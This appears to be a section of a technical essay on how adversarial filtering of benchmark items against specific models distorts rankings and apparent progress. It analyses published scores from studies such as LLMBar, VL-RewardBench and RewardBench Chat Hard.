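Filtering also lowers the score of any model whose mistakes overlap with F's, though by less than it lowers F's own. Sharing a base model, the pretrained network that developers train further, is enough to cause this. Phang and colleagues trained the models they tested separately from the partly trained copies that supplied representations to the filter. A tested model and a filter model could still come from the same base, and when they did, the tested model almost always fell several places in the ranking and never rose.

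The same study also covers ANLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, which people wrote with a model in the loop. The second and third rounds were built from items that a version of RoBERTa-large got wrong after training on ANLI's earlier items and ordinary data. Phang and colleagues trained their own RoBERTa-large on the ordinary data only, and it still scored markedly below chance on both rounds, while most other models scored around chance. The weaknesses evidently came from the base model and persisted despite different training.

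VL-RewardBench shows a similar pattern. Its filter used one version of LLaVA-OneVision-7B, and its results include another version that was not used in the filter. This second version scored 32.2% on the general pairs and 20.1% on the hallucination pairs, almost the same as Qwen2-VL-7B, which was used in the filter. InternVL2-8B, a model of similar size from neither the LLaVA nor the Qwen series, scored 41.1% on the hallucination pairs. On the reasoning pairs, which did not go through this filter, InternVL2-8B and the second LLaVA-OneVision were only two points apart. This suggests that the filter also lowers the scores of related models, but InternVL2-8B may simply be better at spotting hallucinations. Phi-3.5-Vision, also from outside both series, scored only 22.4% on the hallucination pairs.

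A reward model trained on preferences from language models could also inherit their mistakes, and a filter based on similar LLM judges would then select pairs that expose those mistakes. AlpacaFarm offers one reward model trained on human data and another trained on LLM preferences. The two score almost the same on LLMBar's ordinary pairs, but on the adversarial pairs the model trained on LLM preferences scores 31.1% and the one trained on human data scores 38.0%. This is weak evidence, because the gap is only seven points and the order reverses on GPTOut.

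When a judge uses the same model as the filter, changing the judge's prompt does little to raise its score. Zeng and colleagues added general rules to the prompt, such as telling the judge to prioritize whether an answer follows the instruction. This raised GPT-4's score on the adversarial pairs from 73.1% to 80.8%, PaLM2's from 60.7% to 65.2% and LLaMA-2-70B's from 32.6% to 37.1%. The score of ChatGPT, the filter model, fell from 32.0% to 30.6%.

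ChatGPT and LLaMA-2-70B scored 79.0% and 77.0% on the ordinary pairs, and both scored more than 40 points lower on the adversarial pairs. PaLM2 started at 82.0% and lost about 21 points. The drops for ChatGPT and LLaMA-2 look like those of F and a close relative, but the two models come from different companies. Zeng and colleagues warn that their filter makes the test harder for judges based on ChatGPT in particular, yet LLaMA-2 did just as badly. The adversarial pairs were not drawn from the ordinary pairs, so these drops combine the effect of the filter with the effect of responses built to mislead. Measuring the filter's share would require the judges' scores on the candidates that the vote discarded.

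LLaMA-2's result suggests that models of similar ability can share mistakes without sharing a developer. Phang and colleagues found that the weakest of their 18 models did slightly better on three of the four datasets when a stronger model did the filtering. One explanation they offer is that weak models rely on the same simple rules of thumb. A weak filter model selects items that break those rules, which other weak models also get wrong. A strong filter model gets many of these items right, so they drop out of the test.

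Kim and colleagues studied which traits go with shared mistakes among 349 models on another leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 42% of the time on average. The rate was about seven points higher for models from the same company and about eight points higher for models with the same architecture. It was also higher for models of similar size, and for accurate models even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. If that holds for test pairs as well, a filter built on one leading model could lower the scores of that model's main competitors as well as its own.

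Public information doesn't always reveal which models are related. On the leaderboard with 71 models, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and on those questions they chose the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two. A test builder who used one as a filter model and the other as an independent comparison would very likely underestimate the bias.

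### What a filter of several models changes

A filter that uses several models can keep a pair if any of them gets it wrong, or only if all of them do. The two rules distribute the drop in scores differently across those models.

The "any" rule keeps every item that at least one filter model got wrong, so the kept set includes all of those models' mistakes. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* used the verdicts of seven judges to keep 245 of 2,092 items this way. Each judge's error rate on those verdicts therefore rises by the same factor, 2,092/245, or about 8.5. A judge that was wrong on 5% of all the items is wrong on about 43% of the kept ones, and one that was wrong on 3% is wrong on about 26%. The seven judges keep their order, but an eighth judge would gain an advantage over them because some of its mistakes would be on discarded items.

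The "all" rule reduces the influence of mistakes specific to each model. Suppose every model is 80% accurate on a pool of 1,000 pairs. They all get the same 50 very hard pairs wrong, and each model's other 150 mistakes are spread at random across the remaining 950.

| Unrelated filter models, all of which must fail | Pairs in the kept set | Very hard pairs among them | Score of an equally good outside model |
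|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 50 | 63% |
| 2 | 74 | 50 | 27% |
| 4 | 51 | 50 | 1% |

The filter models all score 0% in this extreme example. With one filter model, most of the kept pairs are ones that model got wrong through bad luck or its own quirks, which gives the outside model an unearned 63-point advantage. With four unrelated filter models, almost all the kept pairs are ones that every model fails, so the advantage nearly vanishes. The test is then fair but useless, because every model scores close to zero. In practice, some models can correctly judge pairs that four small models get wrong, so a real test built this way can still separate stronger models from weaker ones.

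The "all" rule works much less well if the filter models are related. Suppose the four models share another 50 mistakes that are peculiar to their family. The filter keeps these 50 pairs because all four models fail them, and they make up half of the roughly 100 pairs kept. The filter models score 0% on this set and the outside model scores about 42%. Adding more models from the same family would not help.

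VL-RewardBench runs this risk because three of its four filter models are LLaVA models, but Li and colleagues have evidence that the filter also caught mistakes that other model families make. Google's Gemini models scored above 95% on pairs drawn at random in the same task proportions. On the filtered pairs, Gemini-1.5-Pro scored 50.8% on general questions and 72.5% on hallucinations. A large model from another company thus lost more than 20 points on pairs that small models had selected, which means the mistakes overlap well beyond one family. The LLaVA and Qwen models may still lose additional points because they were used to build the filter.

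Phang and colleagues, who used a single model in each filter, suggest combining a varied group of models or weighting items according to which filter models would keep them. They expect this to reduce the penalty on any one model but require much more computation.

A test builder can also look for the bias after filtering. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of how safely models handle medical conversations in Japanese, kept only harmful questions that at least two of five model families refused to answer. Refusing is the safe response, so a bias here would raise the filter models' scores. The paper compares the filter models with other versions from the same families, and the filter families with three outside models. The filter families included the strongest performers, Claude and GPT, and the paper attributes the large difference between the filter families and the outside models to the general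 strength of Claude and GPT, not to the filter.

Neither comparison can rule out a bias. If the versions within a family refuse the same questions, the filter helps all of them equally, so comparing them with each other would not show the bias. Comparing families with outside models mixes any help from the filter with real differences in safety. To separate the two, the researchers would need to score the same models on an unfiltered control set and see whether the gap between the families and outside models shrinks.

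## What experiments show about rankings

To separate a filter's bias from real differences in skill, researchers need to score the same models on filtered and unfiltered items, ideally with several different models doing the filtering. Phang and colleagues did this with language-understanding tests. LLMBar and VL-RewardBench each used one filter, so their published scores allow only indirect comparisons, but those scores cover the judges and reward models that developers actually use.

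### Eighteen models, each as filter and test-taker

By 2021, models had passed the human baselines on GLUE and SuperGLUE, two standard collections of language-understanding tests. This left little room to measure further progress, a problem RewardBench would have later. Researchers were turning to filtered and adversarially written items to get harder tests, and Phang and colleagues wanted to know whether a test built that way would be harder for every model or mainly for the one used to build it.

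The experiments used four datasets that nobody had yet filtered against a model. MNLI and SNLI share a three-answer format, so guessing gives 33% on either. Cosmos QA and SocialIQA are multiple-choice tests of common sense. The 18 models ranged from MiniBERTa, a small model with very little pretraining, to the DeBERTa series, the strongest at the time. Each model was evaluated on the full test set and on 18 filtered versions of it, one per filter model. That makes 324 combinations of filter and evaluated model for each dataset, and every result is an average over three training runs of the evaluated model and three runs of the filter.

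Filtering made the tests harder for nearly every model. On the full MNLI test, 16 of the 18 models scored between 81% and 91%. After filtering with DeBERTa-v3-Large, the strongest of the 18, none scored above 45%. Scores fell as the filter model got stronger, except for the very weakest models, whose scores rose slightly.

The rankings were less stable. Which model ranked higher depended on which model had done the filtering, even when Phang and colleagues excluded cases where the filter and the tested model shared a base model. The order changed most on MNLI and SNLI with strong filters. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, most models stayed far above chance after filtering, and stronger models still tended to rank above weaker ones, though the exact order changed.

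Phang and colleagues suggest that filtered data may be unreliable for comparing models, or that the strong filters may leave items so hard that models are close to guessing, which would make their order partly random. The second explanation is plausible because the strongest filters left all 18 models scoring between 35% and 45%, with an average gap of 0.6 points between neighbours. If 1,000 items survived the filter, 0.6 points would be six items, while the standard error of each score would be about 1.5 points. Averaging over nine runs reduces random variation from training, but every run draws its items from the same pool.

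Some of the instability in the rankings existed before filtering. On the full MNLI test, the top six models were within 1.2 points of one another, and on SNLI three of them tied at 92.7%. Scores on Cosmos QA still ranged from 41.6% to 87.6%. So filtering disturbed the rankings most on the two saturated tests, the kind test builders most want to filter, and least on the tests that still separated models reasonably well without it. The comparison is imperfect because the smaller datasets needed different AFLite settings.

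### Models that face their own filter

Phang and colleagues ranked all 18 models on the full test. For each model, they then ranked all 18 again on the version filtered by that model's own base model, and recorded how far that model moved. Every model lost places except the weakest, which were already at the bottom of the ranking.

Noise alone could explain part of these falls in rank. If a strong filter shuffles the ranking, the model that started first can only go down, and on average it will land in the middle. But a shuffle would also lift models that started near the bottom, and no model in the study rose on a test filtered by its own base model. The falls among middling and lower-ranked models are therefore better evidence of bias. For the DeBERTa models at the top, there is no way to tell how much of the fall comes from bias and how much from noise.

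The study's smaller experiment with ANLI, which people wrote with a model in the loop, supports the same conclusion. About half the models scored at chance on the first round, which targeted BERT-Large, while the stronger models scored well above chance. On the two rounds that targeted RoBERTa-Large, only the largest DeBERTa models did clearly better than chance. RoBERTa-Large itself scored below chance on those rounds, although it had ranked sixth of 18 on the full MNLI test.

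The results are milder on AdversarialQA, a reading-comprehension dataset with three sets of questions, each collected against a stronger model than the last. All the tested models scored lower on the sets collected against stronger models, and the target model's scores dropped only slightly more than the others'. Phang and colleagues don't draw firm conclusions from either dataset, because the 18 models they tested included only two of the target models, BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large, and neither was among the strongest.

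None of the 18 models in these experiments were reward models. Most were encoders, which turn text into a representation for a classifier and don't write responses, and the largest had 1.5 billion parameters. The test items had three or more answer options, while reward model test items have two responses. AFLite also selects items by a different rule from the votes used for LLMBar and VL-RewardBench. Reward models probably still drop in the rankings when the filter uses their own base model, because developers make them in much the same way as the models tested, by training a pretrained network further on labelled data. The result is a weaker guide to LLM judges, which skip that training. Neither reward models nor LLM judges are likely to lose exactly the same number of places.

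### LLMBar's scores

Zeng and colleagues tested ten judges and reward models on the ordinary pairs, which no model had filtered, and on the adversarial pairs, which ChatGPT-based judges had filtered. The table gives their scores with plain prompts and their ranks in brackets.

| Judge or reward model | Ordinary pairs | Adversarial pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93.5% (1) | 73.1% (1) |
| ChatGPT, March 2023 version | 82.5% (2) | 39.0% (5) |
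| PaLM2 | 82.0% (3) | 60.7% (2) |
| ChatGPT, June 2023 version | 79.0% (4) | 32.0% (8) |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 77.0% (5) | 32.6% (7) |
| Falcon-180B | 76.0% (6) | 47.6% (4) |
| AlpacaFarm reward model, human data | 70.0% (7) | 38.0% (6) |
| AlpacaFarm reward model, LLM data | 68.0% (8=) | 31.1% (9=) |
| Prometheus | 68.0% (8=) | 47.7% (3) |
| SteamSHP | 63.5% (10) | 31.1% (9=) |

Both versions of ChatGPT fall in the ranking, the March version by three places and the June version by four, as Phang and colleagues' results suggest they would. But two of the models that overtake them, Falcon and Prometheus, do so without judging the responses well. Falcon gave the same verdict in both response orders on only 40% of the adversarial pairs, and a judge that always picks the first response scores exactly 50%. Prometheus, a small model that rates one response at a time from 1 to 5, gave both responses the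 same rating on nearly half the adversarial pairs, and ties count as half a win. When most models score below 50%, a judge that ignores the content moves up the ranking. Without Falcon and Prometheus, the March version of ChatGPT falls one place and the June version two.

Filter bias can't be the main reason for the low scores in the table. LLaMA-2, Falcon, SteamSHP and the AlpacaFarm reward model trained on human preferences were not among the filter's judges, and all of them scored below 50%. SteamSHP, which reads both responses and picks one, scored one point below the June ChatGPT. The other AlpacaFarm reward model is less independent of the filter, because its training labels came from LLMs and the filter's judges came from the same toolkit.

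The difficulty carries over to other models, at least to weak ones. It is harder to tell whether the filter found that difficulty or the researchers had already put it there when they built the pairs. Zeng and colleagues made a further set of 89 pairs, called Constraint, which helps with this question because no model voted on which pairs to keep. They again paired a weak model's response with a better-written one from the source collections. They then searched for a rule that the chosen response happened to satisfy and the rejected one broke, such as containing exactly 23 words or not using the letter f, and added the rule to the instruction. People picked the final pairs for being meaningful text.

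With general rules added to their prompts, the June ChatGPT scored 28.1% on these pairs, LLaMA-2 21.3% and PaLM2 19.1%. Even GPT-4 scored 46.6%. Judges can therefore score far below chance when wrong answers are well written, without any adversarial filtering. Because these pairs test an unusual skill, checking letters and counting words, the exact scores are weak evidence about LLMBar's main pairs. Still, a score of 32% doesn't by itself show that the pairs were filtered.

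### Two versions of ChatGPT

A second filtered set, Negation, shows more clearly which models share ChatGPT's mistakes. Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4 write an unhelpful response to an instruction, then changed the instruction to ask for an unhelpful response, which made that response the right one. They ran the vote against ChatGPT again and checked the remaining pairs by hand. For comparison, they kept the same response pairs with the original instruction and the label reversed.

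With the rules prompt, every judge scored above 97% on the comparison set. A judge that overlooks the request for an unhelpful response gets the comparison pair right and the Negation pair wrong. On Negation, GPT-4 scored 97.5%, PaLM2 80.5%, the June ChatGPT 20.3%, Falcon 9.3% and LLaMA-2 5.9%. The March ChatGPT, a few months older, scored 84.7%.

The March and June versions of ChatGPT were 64 points apart, and two models from other organisations did even worse than the June version. A shared developer was therefore a poor predictor of which judges would fail this test. Success depended on whether a judge took the whole instruction into account, which several unrelated weak judges didn't. The result also depends on the prompt. When Zeng and colleagues asked for reasoning before the verdict, the March version's score fell to 29.7%, because its reasoning often left out the changed instruction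 and favoured the helpful response.

Zeng and colleagues don't specify which version of ChatGPT supplied the filter's votes for either set. This matters because the gap between versions is so large. If the March version did the filtering, it later got most of the selected pairs right under a different prompt, so its original failures were shallow.

GPT-4 wrote the 47 rejected responses in GPTOut, and Zeng and colleagues leave open whether this gives it an unfair advantage there. Their scores are evidence against a large advantage. With the plain prompt, GPT-4 led the June ChatGPT by 33 points on GPTOut and by 38 to 47 points on the other three parts. With its best prompt, GPT-4 scored more than 11 points lower on GPTOut than on any other part. GPT-4 may be bad at spotting the kind of error it makes when it tries to sound right, or the low score may be chance, since the standard error on 47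 pairs is about 6.5 points.

ChatGPT had a similar conflict of interest, which the warnings don't mention. It wrote the rejected responses in GPTInst and some of those in Neighbor, and Zeng and colleagues cite earlier work in which LLM judges favoured responses from similar models. Part of ChatGPT's low score on these pairs may come from a bias towards its own writing, which would have lowered the score even without filtering.

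### Does the separation come from the filter?

The best argument for LLMBar is that it shows differences between judges. Zeng and colleagues ran eight judges, four models with two prompts each, on the earlier tests FairEval, LLMEval² and MT-Bench. The judges scored about the same as one another on all three, and better prompts made little difference. On LLMBar's adversarial pairs, GPT-4 was far ahead of ChatGPT and the better prompts clearly helped. Zeng and colleagues conclude that LLMBar is the better basis for choosing a judge, because a test on which all candidates tie doesn't help with that choice.

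A filter can produce a gap between two equally good judges, as it did with the invented models F and H, so a wide spread of scores does not by itself show that a test is better. The spread could also have two other sources.

One source of the wider gaps between judges is cleaner labels. If a share q of a test's labels are wrong at random, a judge with true accuracy a has a measured accuracy of q + a(1 − 2q), and the gap between any two judges is multiplied by 1 − 2q. With one label in five wrong, a real gap of 20 points is measured as 12. Annotators on MT-Bench agreed with each other only 63% of the time, so its labels may well hide real differences between judges. The other source is the misleading responses, which would fool weak judges with or without a vote.

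Zeng and colleagues tested the same judges with the same rules prompt on two sets without adversarial filtering (the ordinary pairs and Constraint) and two with it, which allows a rough check. The table shows GPT-4's lead in points over each of the other judges.

| GPT-4's lead over | Ordinary, unfiltered | Constraint, unfiltered | Adversarial, filtered | Negation, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
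| ChatGPT, June 2023 | 14 | 19 | 50 | 77 |
| ChatGPT, March 2023 | 12 | 15 | 40 | 13 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 15 | 25 | 44 | 92 |
| PaLM2 | 13 | 28 | 16 | 17 |

GPT-4 leads on every set of pairs, including the ordinary ones, which were selected only for clear labels. Clean labels are therefore enough to separate it from the other models, and the filter did not create its lead. Its lead over PaLM2 is also about the same on the ordinary and adversarial pairs.

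The leads over ChatGPT and LLaMA-2, by contrast, roughly triple on the adversarial pairs. The misleading responses surely explain part of the increase, but to explain all of it they would have to fool ChatGPT and LLaMA-2 much more often than PaLM2, which scored within three points of them on the ordinary pairs. A filter that selects ChatGPT's mistakes, many of which LLaMA-2 shares, would produce this pattern. Using PaLM2 as the voter instead might have lowered PaLM2's score toward the others' and made ChatGPT look better. Nobody seems to have tried this, though the experiment would be inexpensive.

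The evidence that better prompts help is stronger. With rules, a list of criteria for each instruction and a reference answer added to the plain prompt, GPT-4 gained 9.7 points on the adversarial pairs, PaLM2 8.8, LLaMA-2 10.8, the June version of ChatGPT 6.9 and the March version 5.1. If the gains were an artefact of selecting ChatGPT's mistakes, ChatGPT should have gained the most, since rewording a prompt tends to help the model used to filter the test. Both versions gained less than the other three models. LLMBar's finding that prompts matter therefore looks sound, but the gap it reports between GPT-4 and ChatGPT is probably too large.

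### VL-RewardBench's scores

Li and colleagues report results for only one of VL-RewardBench's four filter models, Qwen2-VL-7B. They also report results for LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a close relative of another filter model. The table compares these two with the other small models among the 16. The general and hallucination pairs went through the filter, but not the reasoning pairs.

| Model | General | Hallucination | Reasoning |
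|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B (filter model) | 31.6% | 19.1% | 51.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B (relative of a filter model) | 32.2% | 20.1% | 57.1% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 28.0% | 22.4% | 56.6% |
| Pixtral-12B | 35.6% | 25.9% | 59.9% |
| Molmo-7B | 31.1% | 31.8% | 56.2% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 33.3% | 38.4% | 56.6% |
| InternVL2-8B | 35.6% | 41.1% | 59.0% |

On the general pairs, the filter doesn't seem to have lowered the scores of Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision more than those of the other five models. The other five average 32.7%, about a point above these two, which is well within the standard error of around 3.5 points for 183 pairs. On the 749 hallucination pairs, the other five average 31.9%, about 12 points above the two, and that gap is too large to be sampling noise.

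Filter bias may still not explain the low hallucination ranks. Qwen2-VL-7B came last of all 16 models on hallucination, but it also came last on the reasoning pairs, which were not selected for its mistakes, so it may just be a weak judge. LLaVA-OneVision is stronger evidence of bias, since it ranked 11th on reasoning and 15th on hallucination. But NVLM-D-72B dropped from 4th to 12th and Pixtral from 6th to 13th, and neither was used in the filter. Hallucination and reasoning are different skills, and that alone moves some models by more than four places. Qwen2-VL-72B, also a relative of a filter model, ranked 10th in both categories.

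Li and colleagues take the majority of five runs as each verdict, which probably widens the gaps between judges' scores a little. Majority voting moves a judge's accuracy further from 50%. A judge that is right 40% of the time on every pair would fall to 32%, and one that is right 60% of the time would rise to 68%. Li and colleagues were surprised that Qwen2-VL-72B lost 1.7 points and Molmo-72B lost 2.6 points when they went from one run to five, but both models average below 50% on this benchmark, so a small loss is expected. GPT-4o, which is above 50%, rose from 60.3% to 62.7% with seven runs. GPT-4o-mini doesn't fit the pattern as well, since it is below 50% and barely moved.

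VL-RewardBench also provides fairly good evidence for filtering. The Gemini models scored above 95% on random pairs, which left little room to rank strong models. On the filtered hallucination pairs, the 16 models scored from 19.1% to 72.5%, compared with 51.1% to 70.5% on the unfiltered reasoning pairs. The filtered pairs also separate small models from larger ones in the same series. Llama-3.2 gained 19 points on hallucination between its 11- and 90-billion-parameter versions, and Molmo gained 10.5 between 7 and 72 billion. On reasoning, Llama gained five points and Molmo lost one. Neither series was used in the filter, so their gains can't come from the filter selecting their own mistakes. Qwen2-VL gained 14 points on hallucination, but its smaller version was a filter model, so filtering may explain some of the gain.

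Li and colleagues also checked whether a judge's score on VL-RewardBench predicts how much its choices improve a model's accuracy. They had two models write eight answers to each question in MMMU-Pro, a hard test about images, and let six judges pick the best answer. GPT-4o's picks raised LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy from 35.7% to 52.5%. Across the six judges, the correlation between VL-RewardBench score and accuracy gain was 0.91 for one model and 0.95 for the other.

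That is better evidence than most reward model tests offer, though with six judges a correlation of 0.91 has a 95% interval from roughly 0.4 to 0.99. The correlation also covers the whole benchmark, including reasoning pairs that skipped the filter. Some of those pairs come from MMMU-Pro itself and may account for a good part of the agreement. Correlating the gains with the filtered and unfiltered scores separately would show whether the filtered pairs help predict which judge is useful.

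## How the filter can exaggerate the progress of later models

Test builders run the filter once, with the models available at the time, and developers report scores on the same pairs for years. Newer models were not used in the filter, so they would have some lead over the filter models even if they were no better.

The overlap formula shows how large this false gain can be. Suppose a filter model F and its successor G are each wrong on a share e of the candidate pool, so nothing has improved. If verdicts are stable, F scores 0% on the kept pairs and G scores

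(1 − e) × (1 − φ)

where φ is the correlation between their mistakes. If both are wrong on 20% of the pool and φ is 0.5, G scores 40%, and a leaderboard records 40 points of progress between two equally good models. The false gain vanishes only if G repeats every one of F's mistakes. An LLM judge used as a filter often scores above 0% on a rerun, because of regression to the mean, and that narrows the gap without closing it.

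Most of the false gain should arise in the first step, from the filter models to the models that replace them. Between two later models, the filter still favours the one whose mistakes are less like F's, but it did not select pairs based on either model's mistakes.

### From ChatGPT to GPT-4

LLMBar is a real example of that first step, since its filter used votes from ChatGPT but not from GPT-4. The scores that Zeng and colleagues report for the two models with plain prompts show four different amounts of progress.

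| From ChatGPT to GPT-4 | Ordinary pairs | Adversarial pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 79.0% to 93.5% | 32.0% to 73.1% |
| Points gained | 14.5 | 41.1 |
| Rise relative to the starting score | 18% | 128% |
| Fall in errors | 69% | 60% |
| Growth in the odds of a right verdict | 3.8 times | 5.8 times |

GPT-4's progress looks nearly three times as large on the adversarial pairs when measured in points gained, but the proportional fall in errors is slightly smaller there.

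Each measure has a weakness. ChatGPT had only 21 points left to gain on the ordinary pairs, so no successor could have gained 41 there. Dividing the gain by the starting score is worse, because the filter lowered that score, and dividing by a smaller number makes any gain look larger. The fall in errors avoids both problems, but a filter changes this measure too, so the similar figures of 69% and 60% don't show that the filter did no harm.

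In the invented pool of 700 easy pairs, 200 guesses and 100 misleading pairs, the old judge is right 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. If its successor is right 98%, 90% and 40% of the time, the two score 75% and 91% on the whole pool, a gain of 16 points that removes 62% of the errors. On the pairs that the filter keeps after the old judge's eight votes, they score about 38% and 69%. The gain doubles to 31 points but removes only 50% of the errors, because the filter raised the share of misleading pairs, where the successor removed the smallest share of errors.

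Neither judge changed, so the filter alone produced the pattern seen in LLMBar. With perfectly stable verdicts, the fall in errors instead stays the same or looks larger, because F gets every kept pair wrong and the filter discards the pairs that only G gets wrong.

The real figures also mix the filter's effect with that of the misleading responses. The ordinary set has only 100 pairs, so GPT-4's error rate of 6.5% has a standard error of about 2.5 points. That uncertainty alone means the fall in errors could be anywhere from 46% to 92%.

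PaLM2 again differs from ChatGPT and LLaMA-2-70B when progress is measured by the fall in errors. GPT-4 makes 64% fewer errors than PaLM2 on the ordinary pairs but only 32% fewer on the adversarial ones. Compared with LLaMA-2-70B, GPT-4 makes 72% and 60% fewer errors, which is similar to its improvement over ChatGPT.

### Later models on LLMBar

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *REIFE*, tested 38 general models on both LLMBar sets with a single prompt adapted from LLMBar's. They added two sets that no judge had filtered: 200 pairs from MTBench, in which graduate students compared chatbot conversations, and 411 from InstruSum, in which people compared summaries written to a specific request. They kept only the InstruSum pairs on which the annotators fully agreed, so that set is the closest thing to a clean unfiltered control, though summarising is a different task.

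Two series of open models of about 70 billion parameters show how much the starting point matters.

| Test set | Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 | Points gained | Qwen 1.5 to Qwen 2.5 | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, ordinary | 80.0% to 90.5% | 10.5 | 88.5% to 90.5% | 2.0 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 32.4% to 79.3% | 46.9 | 59.7% to 67.7% | 8.0 |
| MTBench | 72.2% to 82.2% | 10.0 | 75.0% to 82.5% | 7.5 |
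| InstruSum | 66.9% to 79.4% | 12.5 | 69.2% to 74.1% | 4.9 |

Llama gained about four times as much on the adversarial pairs as on any other set. Its errors also fell most there, by 69%, compared with 38% on InstruSum. Qwen's gain on the adversarial pairs is close to its gain on MTBench. The obvious difference is that Llama 2 started at 32%, as ChatGPT did, while Qwen 1.5 started at 60%. The Llama results on LLMBar alone would suggest that judges had improved enormously, while the other three sets show a solid but ordinary improvement. MTBench probably understates the improvement, because its annotators agree only 81% of the time and the best models all score around 82%.

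Strong models can also show gains confined to the adversarial pairs. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model, scored 88.6% on those pairs against GPT-4's 79.3%, but was three points behind GPT-4 on the ordinary pairs, 2.5 behind on MTBench and one ahead on InstruSum. These scores could mean that o1-mini is better at spotting a polished wrong answer, or that its mistakes fall outside the set that ChatGPT's votes selected.

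Liu and colleagues then combined 25 open models with 15 judging methods to make 375 judges. The judges' ranking on LLMBar's adversarial pairs correlated much less with their rankings on the other three sets. Most adversarial pairs were of medium difficulty, with some judges right and some wrong, and Liu and colleagues suggest that distinct sets of pairs may fool different judges. The false gain depends on such differences, because the later model must fail on different pairs from the filter model. But most pairs would also be of medium difficulty if strong judges got nearly every pair right and weak judges got nearly every pair wrong, even if there were no distinct sets.

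The pairs were still hard for small judges in late 2026. *VERA* (2026), which proposes updating judges periodically, raised an 8-billion-parameter judge's score on the adversarial pairs to 64.95%, from 59.63% for the better baseline. At 14 billion parameters, the score rose from 57.05% to 70.18%. The paper reports the larger gain as 23%, relative to the starting score, which is equivalent to 13 percentage points or 31% fewer errors. *VERA* also warns against reading such gains as uniform improvement, citing its own safety and consistency results.

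### LLMBar inside RewardBench

Reward models are mostly tested on these pairs in RewardBench's Chat Hard section, where Lambert and colleagues combined LLMBar with 37 MT-Bench pairs whose responses had similar ratings. The adversarial pairs make up 70% of the section, so a reward model that guessed at random on them and got everything else right would score about 65%.

The separate Chat section has 358 pairs, which Lambert and colleagues selected by the strength of the models that wrote the responses or by the responses' ratings. Two papers from February 2026, *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* and *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, list scores on both sections for many reward models, most of them from 2024. The table combines these scores with Lambert and colleagues' scores for FsfairX and ArmoRM.

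| Reward model | Chat | Chat Hard |
|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, 8 billion parameters | 99.4% | 65.1% |
| ArmoRM, 8 billion | 96.9% | 76.8% |
| OffsetBias, 8 billion | 97.2% | 81.8% |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | 95.8% | 87.1% |
| Skywork-Reward, 8 billion | 94.7% | 88.4% |
| Skywork-Reward, 27 billion | 95.8% | 91.4% |

ArmoRM ranked first in Lambert and colleagues' 2024 results. The larger Skywork model, which has the highest Chat Hard score in either paper, scores 14.6 points higher than ArmoRM on Chat Hard and 1.1 points lower on Chat. Its overall RewardBench score, the average of four sections, is 3.0 or 3.4 points higher, depending on which of two published Safety scores for ArmoRM is right. The Chat Hard gain alone adds 3.65 points to that average, so all the net progress between these two models comes from the section in which most pairs went through a filter.

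The Chat section can't show whether that progress is real, because ArmoRM made only about 11 mistakes on the section's 358 pairs, which left almost no room for improvement. Progress on Chat Hard also seems to have slowed. The 8-billion-parameter model in *Mitigating Reward Hacking* scored 89.7%, only 1.3 points above the Skywork model of the same size.

LLMBar's filter did not use judgments from any of these reward models, so it could exaggerate their progress only if the early ones made the same mistakes as ChatGPT. They probably did to some extent, given that both AlpacaFarm reward models scored below 40% on the adversarial pairs. How much of the 14.6 points this explains is unknown.

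### Other reasons for a rise

A rising score may reflect real resistance to superficial quality. Liu and colleagues report good evidence of this for OffsetBias, a judge trained to resist known biases. It scored 79.9% on the adversarial pairs, compared with 43.6% for Llama-3-8B, the model it was trained from. It also gained 17.5 points on the ordinary pairs, 7.5 on MTBench and 13.1 on InstruSum. A filter built on ChatGPT's mistakes can't explain the gains on MTBench and InstruSum.

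Prometheus 2, a judge model trained from the open model Mixtral, shows that the adversarial pairs can also detect a real loss. It scored slightly higher than Mixtral on the ordinary pairs and MTBench but 21.6 points lower on the adversarial pairs. It also scored 4.3 points lower on InstruSum, so the drop was probably not an artifact of the filter.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that, among thirteen models, those that made fewer errors on LLMBar's adversarial pairs also did better on the paper's own robustness measures. This is weaker evidence, because almost any two tests will agree on the order of models that range from weak to strong. The agreement also doesn't show whether LLMBar exaggerates the differences between the models.

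A reward model could also raise its LLMBar score by learning to distrust polish rather than ignore it. A model that distrusts polish loses points whenever the better response is also the more polished one. FsfairX made about two mistakes on the Chat section, and the larger Skywork model made about 15. The difference is too large to be explained by chance, but these two models are the extremes of the table. A test can detect distrust of polish only if it includes pairs in which the polished response is the correct one.

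Researchers may also have fitted their prompts to the test. Zeng and colleagues developed their prompting methods from what they learned on LLMBar and compared them on the same pairs. One of their rules is that a response should contain no more and no less than the instruction asks for, which nearly describes what is wrong with many of the rejected responses.

Zeng and colleagues proposed telling the judge to write its own criteria and reference answer first. In Liu and colleagues' averages over 25 open models, this added 4.8 points on the adversarial pairs and 1.9 on the ordinary ones, while scores on MTBench and InstruSum fell by less than a point. A method that helps only on the test that inspired it has probably adapted to that test, or at least to its definition of a good response.

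The prompt can change which test set a model scores higher on. With the LLMBar-style prompt, GPT-4o scored 84.5% on the adversarial pairs and 79.8% on MTBench. With the prompt from AlpacaEval, a popular chatbot benchmark, it scored 70.2% on the adversarial pairs and 83.7% on MTBench.

This makes scores from different papers hard to compare. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports 70.2% for Llama-3.1-70B on Chat Hard. Liu and colleagues report 90.5% and 79.3% for the same model on the two LLMBar sets, which contain 419 of Chat Hard's 456 pairs. Even if the model got the other 37 pairs wrong, it would score about 75% on Chat Hard. Different prompts most likely explain the five-point gap, which is larger than the improvement many papers claim.

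Holding out part of a test is the usual protection against overfitting to it. *Beyond Rubrics* develops its judging instructions on 350 of a test's 1,327 cases and scores the instructions on the rest. This would help less on a filtered test, because both parts would contain pairs that the same filter model got wrong, and a prompt that happens to correct those mistakes would do well on both.

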